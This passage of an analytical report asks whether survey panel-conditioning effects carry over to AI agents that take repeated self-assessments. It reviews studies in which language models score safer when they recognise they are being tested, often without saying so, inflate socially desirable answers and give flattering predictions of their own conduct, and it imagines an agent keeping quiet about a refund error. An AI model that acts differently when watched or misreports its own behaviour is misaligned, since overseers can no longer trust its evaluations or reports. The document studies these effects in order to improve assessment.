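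In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average, and in the smallest Qwen3 model by 71 points. But a large coupling doesn't always mean a different answer. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.999 is a coupling of 2.3, more than three times the one in the chess example, although the model would almost always say "Yes" in both cases. For about two-thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models were at least 99% certain of their answer to the second question when asked it alone.

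Kang had the same difficulty in an audit of question order, which used the same small Qwen model whose couplings depended on the prompt. The model's answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions when it answered directly, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Switching the labels for "yes" and "no" also changed some of the results materially. Answers that are already almost certain leave little room for an opinion to become firmer. They also aren't good evidence of a firm opinion if switching the labels can change them.

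### What a question does inside a model

*Don't Ask* reports a more direct test of how questions affect a model's internal activity. The researchers built probes, simple formulas that read a property from that activity, for four properties they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. (The names describe how the model writes when a property is high or low, and imply nothing about feelings.) Eight models each held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was, and took a probe reading at the start of its answer. They took a comparison reading at the same point after the user's real next message.

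A question about emotion and a question about the length of the model's last reply each shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. If the model had been reflecting on its happiness, the two questions should have had different effects. Both asked only for a number, so the sudden change of task may have been enough to move the reading.

The questions didn't make the readings steadier either. Readings at the start of two consecutive replies, with no rating question in between, had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between the reading after the user's real message and the reading after a question was only 0.12 for the rating question and 0.15 for the question about length. The ratings were also more closely related to the state after the question than to the state before it. Where there was a clear positive association, the reading before the question explained 2.0%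 of the variation in the ratings on average, and the reading afterwards explained 13.6%.

The ratings rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points on average over the ten turns, even though the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. The researchers removed each question and its answer before the conversation continued, so the rise must have come from something in the conversations, not from earlier ratings. The retailer's agent could show a similar rise without any reactivity if, as it works, it accumulates text that makes high ratings more likely.

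*Don't Ask* removed the questions each time, so it could not test whether the displacement lasted even until the next turn. Armstrong's two questions came one after the other in a single conversation. Neither study tested whether an effect persists from one session to the next.

### Whether there is an opinion to settle

One could object that this comparison makes no sense because language models have no attitudes. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), cited in *Don't Ask*, found that models' survey answers depend on the order and labelling of the options, and Kang's result with the labels is similar. If swapping two labels changes the answer, it is hard to say what opinion the answer expressed.

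Conditioning can occur without an opinion, though, as long as some state carries over. A web browser that has stored the address from last year's form will enter it on this year's, so the earlier form affects the later one even though the browser has no opinion about where anyone lives. If the agent finds "item 7: 3" in its notes and answers 3 again because of it, that is panel conditioning in the same limited sense.

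The objection has more force against the claim that repeated questions crystallise an attitude. An attitude crystallises when a loose tendency becomes a firm one, which persists when someone rewords the question or reorders the options and also shows in what the agent does. Copying an old rating does not make a tendency firm. Suppose that in December the agent rates item 7 at 5 but also agrees that "It is fine to keep quiet about a fault that the customer has not spotted." It has probably picked up a number, or a habit of agreeing, rather than a view about candour. If it rejects the new statement, its view may be broader, but the retailer would still need to know whether the assessments had produced it.

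The objection also assumes that human respondents have more settled attitudes than the cognitive stimulus hypothesis does. On that hypothesis, many people improvise an answer at the first interview and form an attitude later, because the question made them think. Crystallisation would therefore begin with an unstable answer in either a person or an agent, so an unstable first answer doesn't rule it out. But a person can go on to form the attitude in her own head, whereas an agent needs notes or further training.

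### From firmer opinions to stored ratings

Four parts of the human account might carry over to an agent: accessibility, consistency, extremity and reflection between waves. Each carries over only if the three premises set out earlier hold: there is a trace, it is active at the right moment, and it has the predicted effect.

**Accessibility.** Answering a question doesn't leave a model with fixed weights with an attitude that is easier to reach, but a saved note could have a similar effect. The agent could report the verdict in the note without weighing the matter again, as the respondent can with "I don't trust him". The agent is more likely to retrieve such a note during a questionnaire than during a complaint, so this mechanism is plausible for later ratings but doubtful for conduct. No study here has tested it on an agent's answers to a repeated questionnaire, and Armstrong's results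 suggest that a model can read an earlier answer and move away from it.

Consistency between waves is probably the easiest effect to produce, because an agent that copies its January ratings will agree with itself perfectly. Such freezing would not show whether the agent's views were coherent. It would also keep the average at 3.4, so it cannot explain the rise to 4.1. The greater danger is that it would hide a real change in how the agent treats customers.

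The Socratic kind of consistency, in which different answers come to fit together, has weaker support. Within one conversation, the models' first answers in Armstrong's experiment did affect later ones, but the effect varied so much with the model and the prompt that the third premise fails as a general rule. The experiment gave the models little chance to reflect, because the answers were single words and Armstrong turned off the step-by-step reasoning that the Qwen3 models can do before answering. Nobody has ruled out that an agent reasoning at length about its old ratings would notice a conflict and resolve it.

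**Extremity** has the least support. A fixed-weight model has no links that strengthen with use. The nearest equivalent is software that drops qualifications when it rewrites a note, but the studies of rewriting don't show that ratings drift towards the ends of the scale.

Extremity is also a poor explanation of the retailer's figures. It moves ratings away from the midpoint, so a 4 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 1, but a 3 has no side to move towards. Item 7 started at 3. The average is hard to explain as well. Suppose all the January ratings were 2s, 3s and 4s. An average of 3.4 over 20 items then means that there were eight more 4s than 2s. If every 4 became a 5 and every 2 became a 1, the average would be

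3 + (8 × 2) / 20 = 3.8

which is still below 4.1. And if extremity were at work, the retailer would see the low ratings fall while the high ones rose.

An agent that does nothing between tasks cannot reflect on its earlier answers between waves of testing. Software that rewrites notes in the background comes closer to reflecting, but rewording an old rating is not the same as thinking about it.

The agent could also reflect during its ordinary work. After rating item 7, it might start to record how customers react to hidden faults, much as a respondent might start to read about a politician. This would require the old note to surface while the agent was dealing with complaints. If Pennay and colleagues are right that people reflect more when they expect another interview, the schedule could matter too. An agent whose notes show the same questionnaire arriving on the first of every month could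 expect the next one. An experiment could test whether agents use such information to prepare their answers, but none of the studies described here has done so.

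## Learning the questionnaire and giving the approved answer

A respondent can answer differently at the second wave without having thought about the topic in between. She may have learned from the first wave which answers lead to more questions, how the rating scales work, or that nothing bad happens to people who admit things. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, distinguish gaining experience with surveys in general from becoming familiar with particular questions. Either kind of learning could make a panel member's answers better or worse.

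### Saying no to avoid the next question

Survey researchers use the term motivated misreporting for giving a false answer to escape follow-up questions. It can happen with other questions besides yes/no ones. If a survey asks five questions about each friend a respondent names, she can avoid 20 questions by naming two friends instead of six. Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, cite work by Silber and colleagues (2019) as evidence that people shorten questionnaires about their social networks in this way.

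It is less clear that panels teach people to misreport to save time. Kraemer and colleagues review research in which experienced respondents reported fewer household members and were less likely to say they belonged to a political party. They also review two studies by Bach and Eckman that found no change in misreporting over time. In the General Social Survey, experienced respondents reported more adults in the household than newcomers, which doesn't look like an attempt to save time.

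Motivated misreporting is a special case of satisficing, which means taking shortcuts to get through a survey with less effort. Other shortcuts include picking the first option on the list, agreeing with every statement, saying "don't know", and giving the same rating throughout a grid. If repetition bores people, they should take more shortcuts with each wave. But repetition also makes the questions easier, which should lead people to take fewer. If a study finds no change, the two effects may have cancelled out.

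### Six rounds of the same questions

Two German research institutes, GESIS (for the social sciences) and ZPID (for psychology), ran experiments with Utrecht University to test the effects of repeating survey questions. ZPID's *Mechanisms of Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies* describes the design. In the GESIS Panel, which recruits from a random sample of the population, people answered the same questions one, three or six times, with two to three months between waves. In an online panel without random recruitment, the researchers varied both the number of repetitions (one to six) and the interval (one month or two to three months). When a group skipped the repeated questions in a wave, its members answered a questionnaire on another topic, so everyone gained the same general experience of surveys and only their familiarity with the particular questions differed.

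Kraemer and colleagues used this design in an online panel. They assigned 883 people to receive the same six questions, on subjects such as housing and the causes of crime, in all six waves, and 880 people to receive them only in the last. To measure shortcuts, they randomly gave people different versions of each question. Suppose 40% of people choose "poverty" as the main cause of crime when it is first on the list, but only 30% do when it is last. The extra 10 points must come from its position.

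People took shortcuts in every wave, enough to shift some estimates by 15% or more. But the number of shortcuts didn't rise or fall as the waves went on, and neither the length of the interval nor the respondents' motivation made a difference. This is good evidence that six rounds of the same questions don't make people noticeably lazier. However, between 36% and 47% of each group had dropped out by the last wave, and tired people may have been among the first to leave. The participants also belonged to a commercial panel, so most had probably learned how surveys work long before the experiment began.

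*Panel Conditioning in a Mixed-Mode Probability Panel*, by Kraemer, Koßmann and colleagues, compared 3,273 experienced members of the GESIS Panel with 1,447 new ones in late 2016, though members were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The experienced members answered faster, were more likely to rush, and said "don't know" less often. The groups did not differ significantly in giving identical answers down a grid, misreporting to avoid follow-up questions, or giving socially desirable answers.

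*Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) later compared three groups of members with different amounts of experience. Rushing was 6.0 percentage points more common among the most experienced than among the least. Experienced members took less time even when the analysis controlled for rushing, which the researchers interpret as a sign of practice. Speed alone can't show that, because people finish sooner whether they have learned the scale or stopped reading carefully. The study found no difference in "don't know" answers, so the reduction in the 2016 comparison may not be reliable.

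### Why familiarity can make people more or less honest

Experience could also change how willing people are to give an unflattering answer. Burgard and colleagues call a question sensitive if it invites a socially undesirable answer, feels intrusive, or would make people worry about who might see the answer. Questions about drug use, sexual partners and undeclared income are examples.

Someone who has taken drugs might deny it in the first wave of a survey because he fears that his employer will find out. If nothing happens and the survey organisation seems trustworthy, he might admit it in the second wave. Waterton and Lievesley proposed this trust explanation in 1989. NORC, an American survey organisation, also notes that familiarity can increase trust and lead to more truthful answers.

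The other man admits his drug use at the first wave, feels ashamed, and denies it at the second. Researchers call this recanting, and have found it mostly in studies of drug use among teenagers and young adults. If the question was whether he had *ever* taken drugs, the second answer must be false and the change is in his reporting, but if it was about the past month, he may have stopped.

If 5% of a panel behave like the first man and 5% like the second, the share who admit drug use stays the same, although one person in ten has changed his answer. An earlier interview can therefore change some people's answers even when its average effect is near zero.

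A meta-analysis by Burgard and colleagues combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new respondents from 19 reports. They expected experienced respondents to be more candid about sensitive attitudes, because of greater trust, and less candid about sensitive behaviour, because they would take back earlier admissions. Neither effect was significant, and the average differences were very small, but some studies found medium or strong effects in both directions.

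Asking people more often made no difference either, although in about half of the comparisons the experienced group had answered only once before. Differences were smaller when the gap between waves was longer, especially for attitudes. This result is uncertain because Burgard and colleagues used the absolute size of each difference, to measure the strength of an effect regardless of its direction. Chance alone makes absolute differences larger than zero, and more so in small samples. If the studies with long gaps had larger samples, they would show smaller differences even without any conditioning. The online experiment found no effect of the interval, but it examined shortcuts, not sensitive questions.

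In Australia, Pennay and colleagues found that socially desirable answers to 13 questions became slightly more common over four yearly waves, the opposite of what the trust explanation predicts. The researchers suggest that members become attached to the panel and want to make a good impression on it. A person's initial answers were among the main predictors of change. Chance would produce some of this change, since a person who gives unusually undesirable answers one year will tend to give more typical ones the next. It wouldn't raise the overall average, but the pandemic, which began halfway through the study, might have.

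The evidence on refusals is also mixed. In the General Social Survey, people were less likely to withhold their income or phone details at their second interview, but in the GESIS Panel, the most experienced members were more likely to refuse sensitive questions. Perhaps trust grows when respondents meet interviewers, which does not happen in the GESIS Panel because it is run by post and internet. Or perhaps experienced members have learned that refusing has no consequences. Familiarity with a survey can make people more or less honest, and any effect is usually small.

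### When a model recognises a personality test

Language models give socially desirable answers too. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire that measures five broad traits, with ratings from 1 to 5. They varied how many items went into each prompt, and started a new session for every batch so that the model could not see its earlier answers. The largest shifts were in GPT-4, which is now several generations old:

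| GPT-4's average score | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Scores on all five traits moved in the direction people generally want, down for neuroticism and up for the other four. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people.

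A single item such as "I keep my promises" could come from many kinds of text, but several such items together look like a personality test. When Salecha and colleagues showed models five random items and asked for their source, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The best evidence that recognition caused the shift in answers is that telling GPT-4 it was taking such a survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five items did, even when the prompt held only one.

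Models that recognize a survey about equally well can shift their scores by different amounts. Claude 3 identified the survey about as reliably as GPT-4 did, but with ten items in a prompt its scores shifted by only 0.22 or 0.41 points, depending on the version, while GPT-4's shifted by 0.71. Part of the shift may come from a habit of agreeing. When Salecha and colleagues reworded all the items so that agreement meant less of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell by about half.

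The retailer's agent sees all 20 items at once, so it could probably recognise the assessment as easily in January as in December. Notes about earlier assessments would help the agent more when a test is hard to recognise, for example if the retailer disguised item 7 as a customer's complaint and the agent had notes on earlier disguised tests.

### Choosing between two good answers

The obvious remedy is to ask questions that have no approved answer. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this with nine 2025 models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, answering once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

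The models answered the same 60 statements in two formats. In the ordinary format, they rated each statement separately. In the other, the statements came in 30 pairs, and the models marked on a 7-point scale which of the two was more accurate. The statements in each pair described different traits but differed by at most 0.18 on a 9-point desirability scale, so preferring one would do little to make an agent look better. For the retailer, a pair might be "I tell customers about faults they have missed" and "I answer customers without delay".

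Okada and colleagues measured the change for each trait as

effect = average shift between instructions / standard deviation of the shifts

with signs arranged so that a positive value means a shift in the approved direction. If a model raised its 50 characters' scores by 1 point on average, and the individual rises had a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect would be 2. The formula rewards consistency, so the values are not comparable with those of Salecha and colleagues, who divided by the differences among people.

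Across nine models and five traits, all 45 effects were significant with ordinary ratings, but only 4 were with matched pairs. Scores from the matched pairs fit the characters' known personalities less closely, though in most cases still acceptably. The pairs yielded 30 answers instead of 60, which may explain some of that loss.

The experiment shows that current models can inflate ordinary ratings when asked to, and that matched pairs make this much harder. It doesn't show how much models inflate their ratings without being asked. Two of the nine models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also supplied the desirability ratings used to build the pairs, although Okada and colleagues checked these against human norms.

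Switching to matched pairs would help the retailer with only some explanations of the climb. If the agent had learned to rate every virtue more highly, the pairs would show little change, as they should. But if its notes recorded that the retailer especially likes candour, the agent could still choose the candid statement each time, because the pairs are matched for general desirability and not for this retailer's preferences.

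### Knowing how tests are built

A person who has taken many exams gets better at exams, even in subjects she hasn't studied. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in models. They generated about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven typical features of AI safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals, placeholder names and answers that a program can check. They trained three models further on these documents and then gave them safety tests. The documents described what tests look like, so the models could not improve by memorising the questions.

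On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks, a Nemotron model's refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 30.7%, and a Qwen3 model's rose from 8.0% to 22.7%. On another test, which gives a model a motive to act against its operators, the Nemotron model's rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8%.

The third model, GLM 4.7 Flash, fits the account less well. After the training, it refused less often on AgentHarm (43.4%, down from 50.0%) and on a test that included attempts to trick it into complying (85.8%, down from 95.5%). Its harmful actions fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but they fell to 8.0% when the researchers trained it on random web pages instead. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (12.2%, up from 4.5%), so some of its improvement may be general caution. Qwen3 showed no such rise, and training on random web pages made it less safe, so it is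 the clearest case for the proposed effect.

This happened even when the models didn't mention a test. When Deckenbach and colleagues kept only responses in which the model gave no sign of thinking it was being tested, Nemotron still refused more often on five of six measures and Qwen3 on four, by about 9 percentage points on average. A retailer who searched the agent's reasoning for phrases like "this is a test" would have missed these responses.

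This is closer to learning the survey process than to learning particular questions. The models gained this knowledge through training. An agent might also gain it from its own notes on past tests, but none of these studies examined that.

### Does it matter whether the model says so?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark in it that the request may be a test. Researchers disagree about whether such remarks matter. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that they do. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the Goodfire study used about 19 benchmarks and found such remarks in roughly 3 to 6% of responses. Models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the others.

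Another group found that remarks about being tested had little effect on eight open-weight models (which anyone can download). The researchers inserted such a remark into reasoning that had none, or removed it from reasoning that had one and let the model continue. They used 500 items each on harmful requests, actions against human interests, moral dilemmas and political opinions. As a control, they inserted remarks unrelated to testing.

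They used a statistic called ω to measure how much the distribution of answers changed. For a model that splits its answers evenly between two options, an ω of 0.06 means a shift of 3 percentage points. Inserting the remark a third of the way through the reasoning gave an ω of at most 0.06 on every benchmark, and removing it gave at most 0.12.

The two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. If 6% of responses contain a remark, and the remark raises the refusal rate among those responses by 18 percentage points, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. With the lower figures, 3% and 3 points, the rise is about 0.1 points. Both calculations assume that the remark causes the whole difference in refusal rates, which is unlikely. An outrageous request makes a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse, so suspicion and refusal would be correlated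 even if neither caused the other.

The results for Kimi K2.5 conflict. The Goodfire study's causal evidence comes from this one model on one benchmark, Fortress, where awareness raised refusals. The eight-model experiment also included Kimi K2.5 but used its own safety benchmark, on which every model except Qwen3-32B showed almost no change. The choice of model alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the benchmark could. The eight models rarely did anything harmful to begin with, so they had little room to become safer.

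The timing of the remark also matters. A remark at the very start of the reasoning shifted political answers by 11.3 points towards taking no position, but one a third of the way through had almost no effect on the same benchmark, possibly because the models had already settled on an answer. The averages also hide some large shifts in individual models. GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models moved towards taking no position.

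The kind of test the model suspects may matter just as much. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B on Fortress and separated the model's remarks about a test of ability ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") from its remarks about a test of limits. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often after remarks of the first kind. Similarly, a person tries to answer an exam question but not one he thinks comes from an undercover inspector. An experiment that inserts a general remark about testing could mix the two reactions and find no effect.

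### Recognition without words

Even if the remarks themselves do little, recognising a test might still change behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes that could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of six models. At least 93.9% of each model's responses did not mention a test. The probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the response would mention one, with correlations below 0.19.

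Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently when a task looked like a test. They then suppressed every detected mention of a test in the models' reasoning. One model's code still differed between test and ordinary tasks by 7.0 points, and a smaller model's by 65.3. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the result shows only that the difference can persist without those mentions.

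Some evidence comes from a model that nobody trained for this purpose. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Recognizing that it was being tested may have made it behave better, though suppressing features can also damage a model in other ways.

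A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was *real* reduced it further, to 12.2%, so the first drop may not be a reaction to being tested. Perhaps both introductions made the request seem more serious. The result is a poor measure of how a model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

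Given these experiments, a missing remark is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test, and a remark is weak evidence that recognition changed its answer. Training also affects how often the remarks appear. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* followed a model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate jumped when the model learned to imitate another model's responses. In a sample of safety prompts, 21% of those responses mentioned a test. The rate fell in the next stage and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the retailer's provider updated the model in June, remarks about tests could become more common in July even if the agent's notes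 had no effect.

### Which of these an agent could show

None of the studies above let an agent recall its own earlier assessments, and Salecha and colleagues deliberately prevented such recall. The studies therefore don't show whether the human mechanisms could work across months in an agent with a memory store. That can only be inferred, and the answer differs by mechanism.

**Fatigue** has no real counterpart in AI agents. If an agent answers twelve questionnaires over a year and starts each one in a new session, the twelfth is no harder than the first. The agent may copy old ratings from its notes, which would look like a bored respondent's shortcut, but the retrieved text would be the cause.

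Burden avoidance has no default counterpart in a model either, since a model has no free time to protect. But training could create a similar motive. If a developer rewarded short answers and quick completion, and the retailer asked for a written explanation of every rating below 3, an agent that had noted the extra work could start to avoid low ratings, and its average would rise. This would require the follow-up rule, a note about it and a trained preference for finishing early. The retailer's actual questionnaire has no follow-up questions, so burden avoidance can't explain the climb from 3.4 to 4.1.

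The trust explanation applies only if a respondent fears exposure and learns that the fear was groundless, and there is no good reason to assume that a model has such a fear. But an agent can save information about what happened after an assessment. If a manager rewrote its instructions because of a low score in January, a note about that could raise its February ratings, while a note that nobody ever acts on the scores might lower them. The agent would be responding to known consequences rather than growing trust in confidentiality, so promising it that its answers are private would probably not prevent this.

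The effect of practice carries over in part to AI agents. People get faster and perhaps more accurate because they understand the questions better. An agent could save a note on how to interpret an ambiguous item and apply the same interpretation every month, which would make its ratings steadier. It could also save what it has learned about the format of tests, and the results of Deckenbach and colleagues suggest that such knowledge can raise scores without improving ordinary behaviour. Practice may therefore harm the assessment of an agent more than it helps.

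Social desirability is the strongest candidate. Models shift towards approved answers when they recognise a questionnaire, and Okada and colleagues find this unsurprising because developers train models to please people. They compare it with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user seems to believe. Training that rewards approval more heavily could make both worse. But a bias already at full strength in January doesn't make later ratings climb. For that, the agent has to learn something from one assessment that makes the approved answer clearer or more attractive at the next. A manager's reply such as "Good, though I had hoped you would be more open with customers" would be enough, if the agent saved it.

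## Whether an assessment changes an AI agent's later actions

A manager's comment on the agent's answers could raise its later ratings, but an agent can give the approved answer in every assessment and ignore it at work. The retailer would need evidence of what the agent did at work to claim that an assessment changed the agent's conduct.

Suppose in April an assessor asks the retailer's agent what it would do if it found it had made a mistake. The agent replies, "I would always report my own errors," and saves that sentence. In June it refunds a customer £45 for a broken chair instead of £54, and notices the error as it closes the case. The customer hasn't complained, and nobody else is likely to check. The agent can tell its supervisor or say nothing.

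If it tells the supervisor, that doesn't show that the April question had any effect, because the agent might have reported the error anyway. The effect of the question is

effect = P(report | asked in April) − P(report | not asked)

Suppose the agent predicts that it will report all of 100 such errors. It then reports 85, but would have reported only 70 if nobody had asked. The question raised reporting by 15 percentage points and so reduced the prediction's error from 30 points to 15. Sherman described this self-erasing error in people. An assessor who compared the prediction with the agent's conduct would credit the agent with self-knowledge, although the question had produced part of the match.

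The four explanations of the human effect make different demands on this agent:

| Explanation | What the agent would need | What should happen in June |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude accessibility | A leaning of its own for or against reporting errors, which the question makes more influential | An agent inclined to report errors does so more often, and one inclined to hide them hides more |
| Simulation | To have imagined such an error in April and kept something from the exercise | It reports more often, if reporting was easy to imagine |
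| Dissonance | A conflict between its sentence and its silence, and a pressure to remove the conflict | It reports the error or finds an excuse |
| Motivation | An intention that stays active until the agent has carried it out | It reports the first error, and then the effect fades |

### What a model's description of itself is about

On the accessibility account, the agent needs a leaning of its own. Its answer in April may say little about what that leaning is. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are really about themselves. They used nine evaluations, on matters such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules, and twelve model configurations from six developers. (Three of the models appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.)

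They first measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In one evaluation, each condition was an exam subject, and the behaviour was abandoning a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then predicted these rates by 15 methods and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 that they were no guide to it. These are eight of the methods:

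| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given a similar description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, shown its own measured record | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
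| The model, asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance. When models saw the exact items, their answers about themselves fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). The newest and largest models did no better at describing themselves, though the test was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them.

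Most models would probably reply "I would always report my own errors," so that answer is weak evidence about what this agent will do in June. The agent may still have a leaning in its weights that it can't describe, but without retraining, only the saved sentence can carry anything forward from April. If the agent were inclined to hide errors, making that attitude more accessible should lead it to hide more of them, whereas following a saved note about always reporting errors would lead it to hide fewer. Accessibility in the human sense is therefore unlikely to explain a change in the behavior of an agent with fixed weights.

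Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Their direct predictions of their own harmful behaviour were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 15 points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. Self-fulfilling predictions require such a gap, because someone who already behaves as well as he predicts can't improve by matching his prediction. If saved predictions steered behaviour, agents would presumably move towards the same generic picture of a good assistant and become more alike, though this is an inference. Blandfort and Pawar assume that asking a model about its behaviour doesn't influence how it behaves, and treat the mere-measurement effect as a speculative exception.

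Their results also bear on simulation. In a check of the wording, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. Models tended to state a policy ("I would not") when asked about themselves, but to estimate how often agents would do it when asked about agents in general. A model that states a policy has probably not worked through what it would do when it saw £45 where £54 should be.

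An assessor could ask for a more detailed answer, such as "Describe step by step what you would do after refunding the wrong amount." The agent would then have to write a plan, such as noting the order number, calculating the difference and messaging the supervisor. If the plan were saved, it might make reporting more likely in June because the agent would have instructions to follow and less to work out. A person's plan can help in the same way. But some versions of the human explanation also require people to mistake the ease of imagining an action for a wish to do it, and these results give no evidence that a model does this. Simulation is therefore a possible explanation if the agent saves what it imagined, but a very doubtful one if it saves only a single sentence.

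### Teaching a model its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They used a large collection of yes/no questions to measure each model's habit of saying yes. If a model endorses a behaviour 80% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer but only 60% of the time when "no" is, the gap is 0.20. They showed each model sample questions and trained it to state how often it had answered yes to questions like them. They then tested it on categories it had not seen in training.

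| Model | Prediction and gap before training | Prediction after training and new gap | Prediction after training and old gap | How far the gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

(The first three columns of figures are correlations.)

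All four models became better at predicting their own habit, but the training also changed the habit. They also answered other questions differently, even though they had practised only stating numbers about themselves. If the retailer's provider trained its next model on transcripts in which agents promise to report their errors, the new model might therefore report errors at a different rate.

An assessment might shift an agent's behaviour in either direction. In a self-fulfilling prediction, behaviour moves towards what was predicted. Llama's predictions after training matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, which fits this pattern. Qwen's matched its old behaviour better, and the other two models showed hardly any difference. The content of the record may not have caused the change. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on a different task, predicting features of its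 next reply, its decisions in a test of discrimination also became more like those of other models.

The training data differed from a promise because its numbers were accurate, so the model had no flattering prediction to match. The behaviour that changed was also how the model answered yes/no questions, which is closer to filling in a questionnaire than to reporting a wrong refund. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to describe itself can change it, but weak evidence that the change would follow the description.

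### Dissonance and the Putin essays

Dissonance experiments on people often use a method called induced compliance. A researcher persuades participants to argue for a view they don't hold, and afterwards they tend to agree with it more. The shift is larger, or appears only, when they believe they chose freely to make the argument.

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, to write an essay for or against the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, or a control essay on the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four 7-point scales. Its rating of his overall leadership was 1.5 points higher after positive essays than after negative ones, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*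 (2025).

The second study, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice mattered. The researchers ordered the model to write one kind of essay in some conversations. In others they said that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the preprint's figures, the average ratings differed from those after a control essay by these amounts, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
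|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The shift was about a third larger in both directions when GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model had simply written more persuasive essays when it could choose, so they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays. Taking these ratings into account did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but stressed that this does not mean it is conscious.

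However, about three-quarters of the shift occurred without any choice, a condition in which people usually change little. The simplest explanation for that part is that praise in the context makes further praise more likely, whoever wrote it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested this by repeating the first study three times, sometimes with an essay that the user supplied. The ratings moved toward the essay's position even when the model had not written it, although a person would have no reason to feel dissonance about someone else's essay.

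Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, so their experiments do not explain the remaining quarter. They point out that models often react strongly to small differences in wording, and "you may choose" is worded differently from an order. The original team answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) that it had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and said that new data invalidated the critics' evidence. The effect of choice is the most interesting part of the study, but it would need to appear with many different wordings to support a claim about selfhood.

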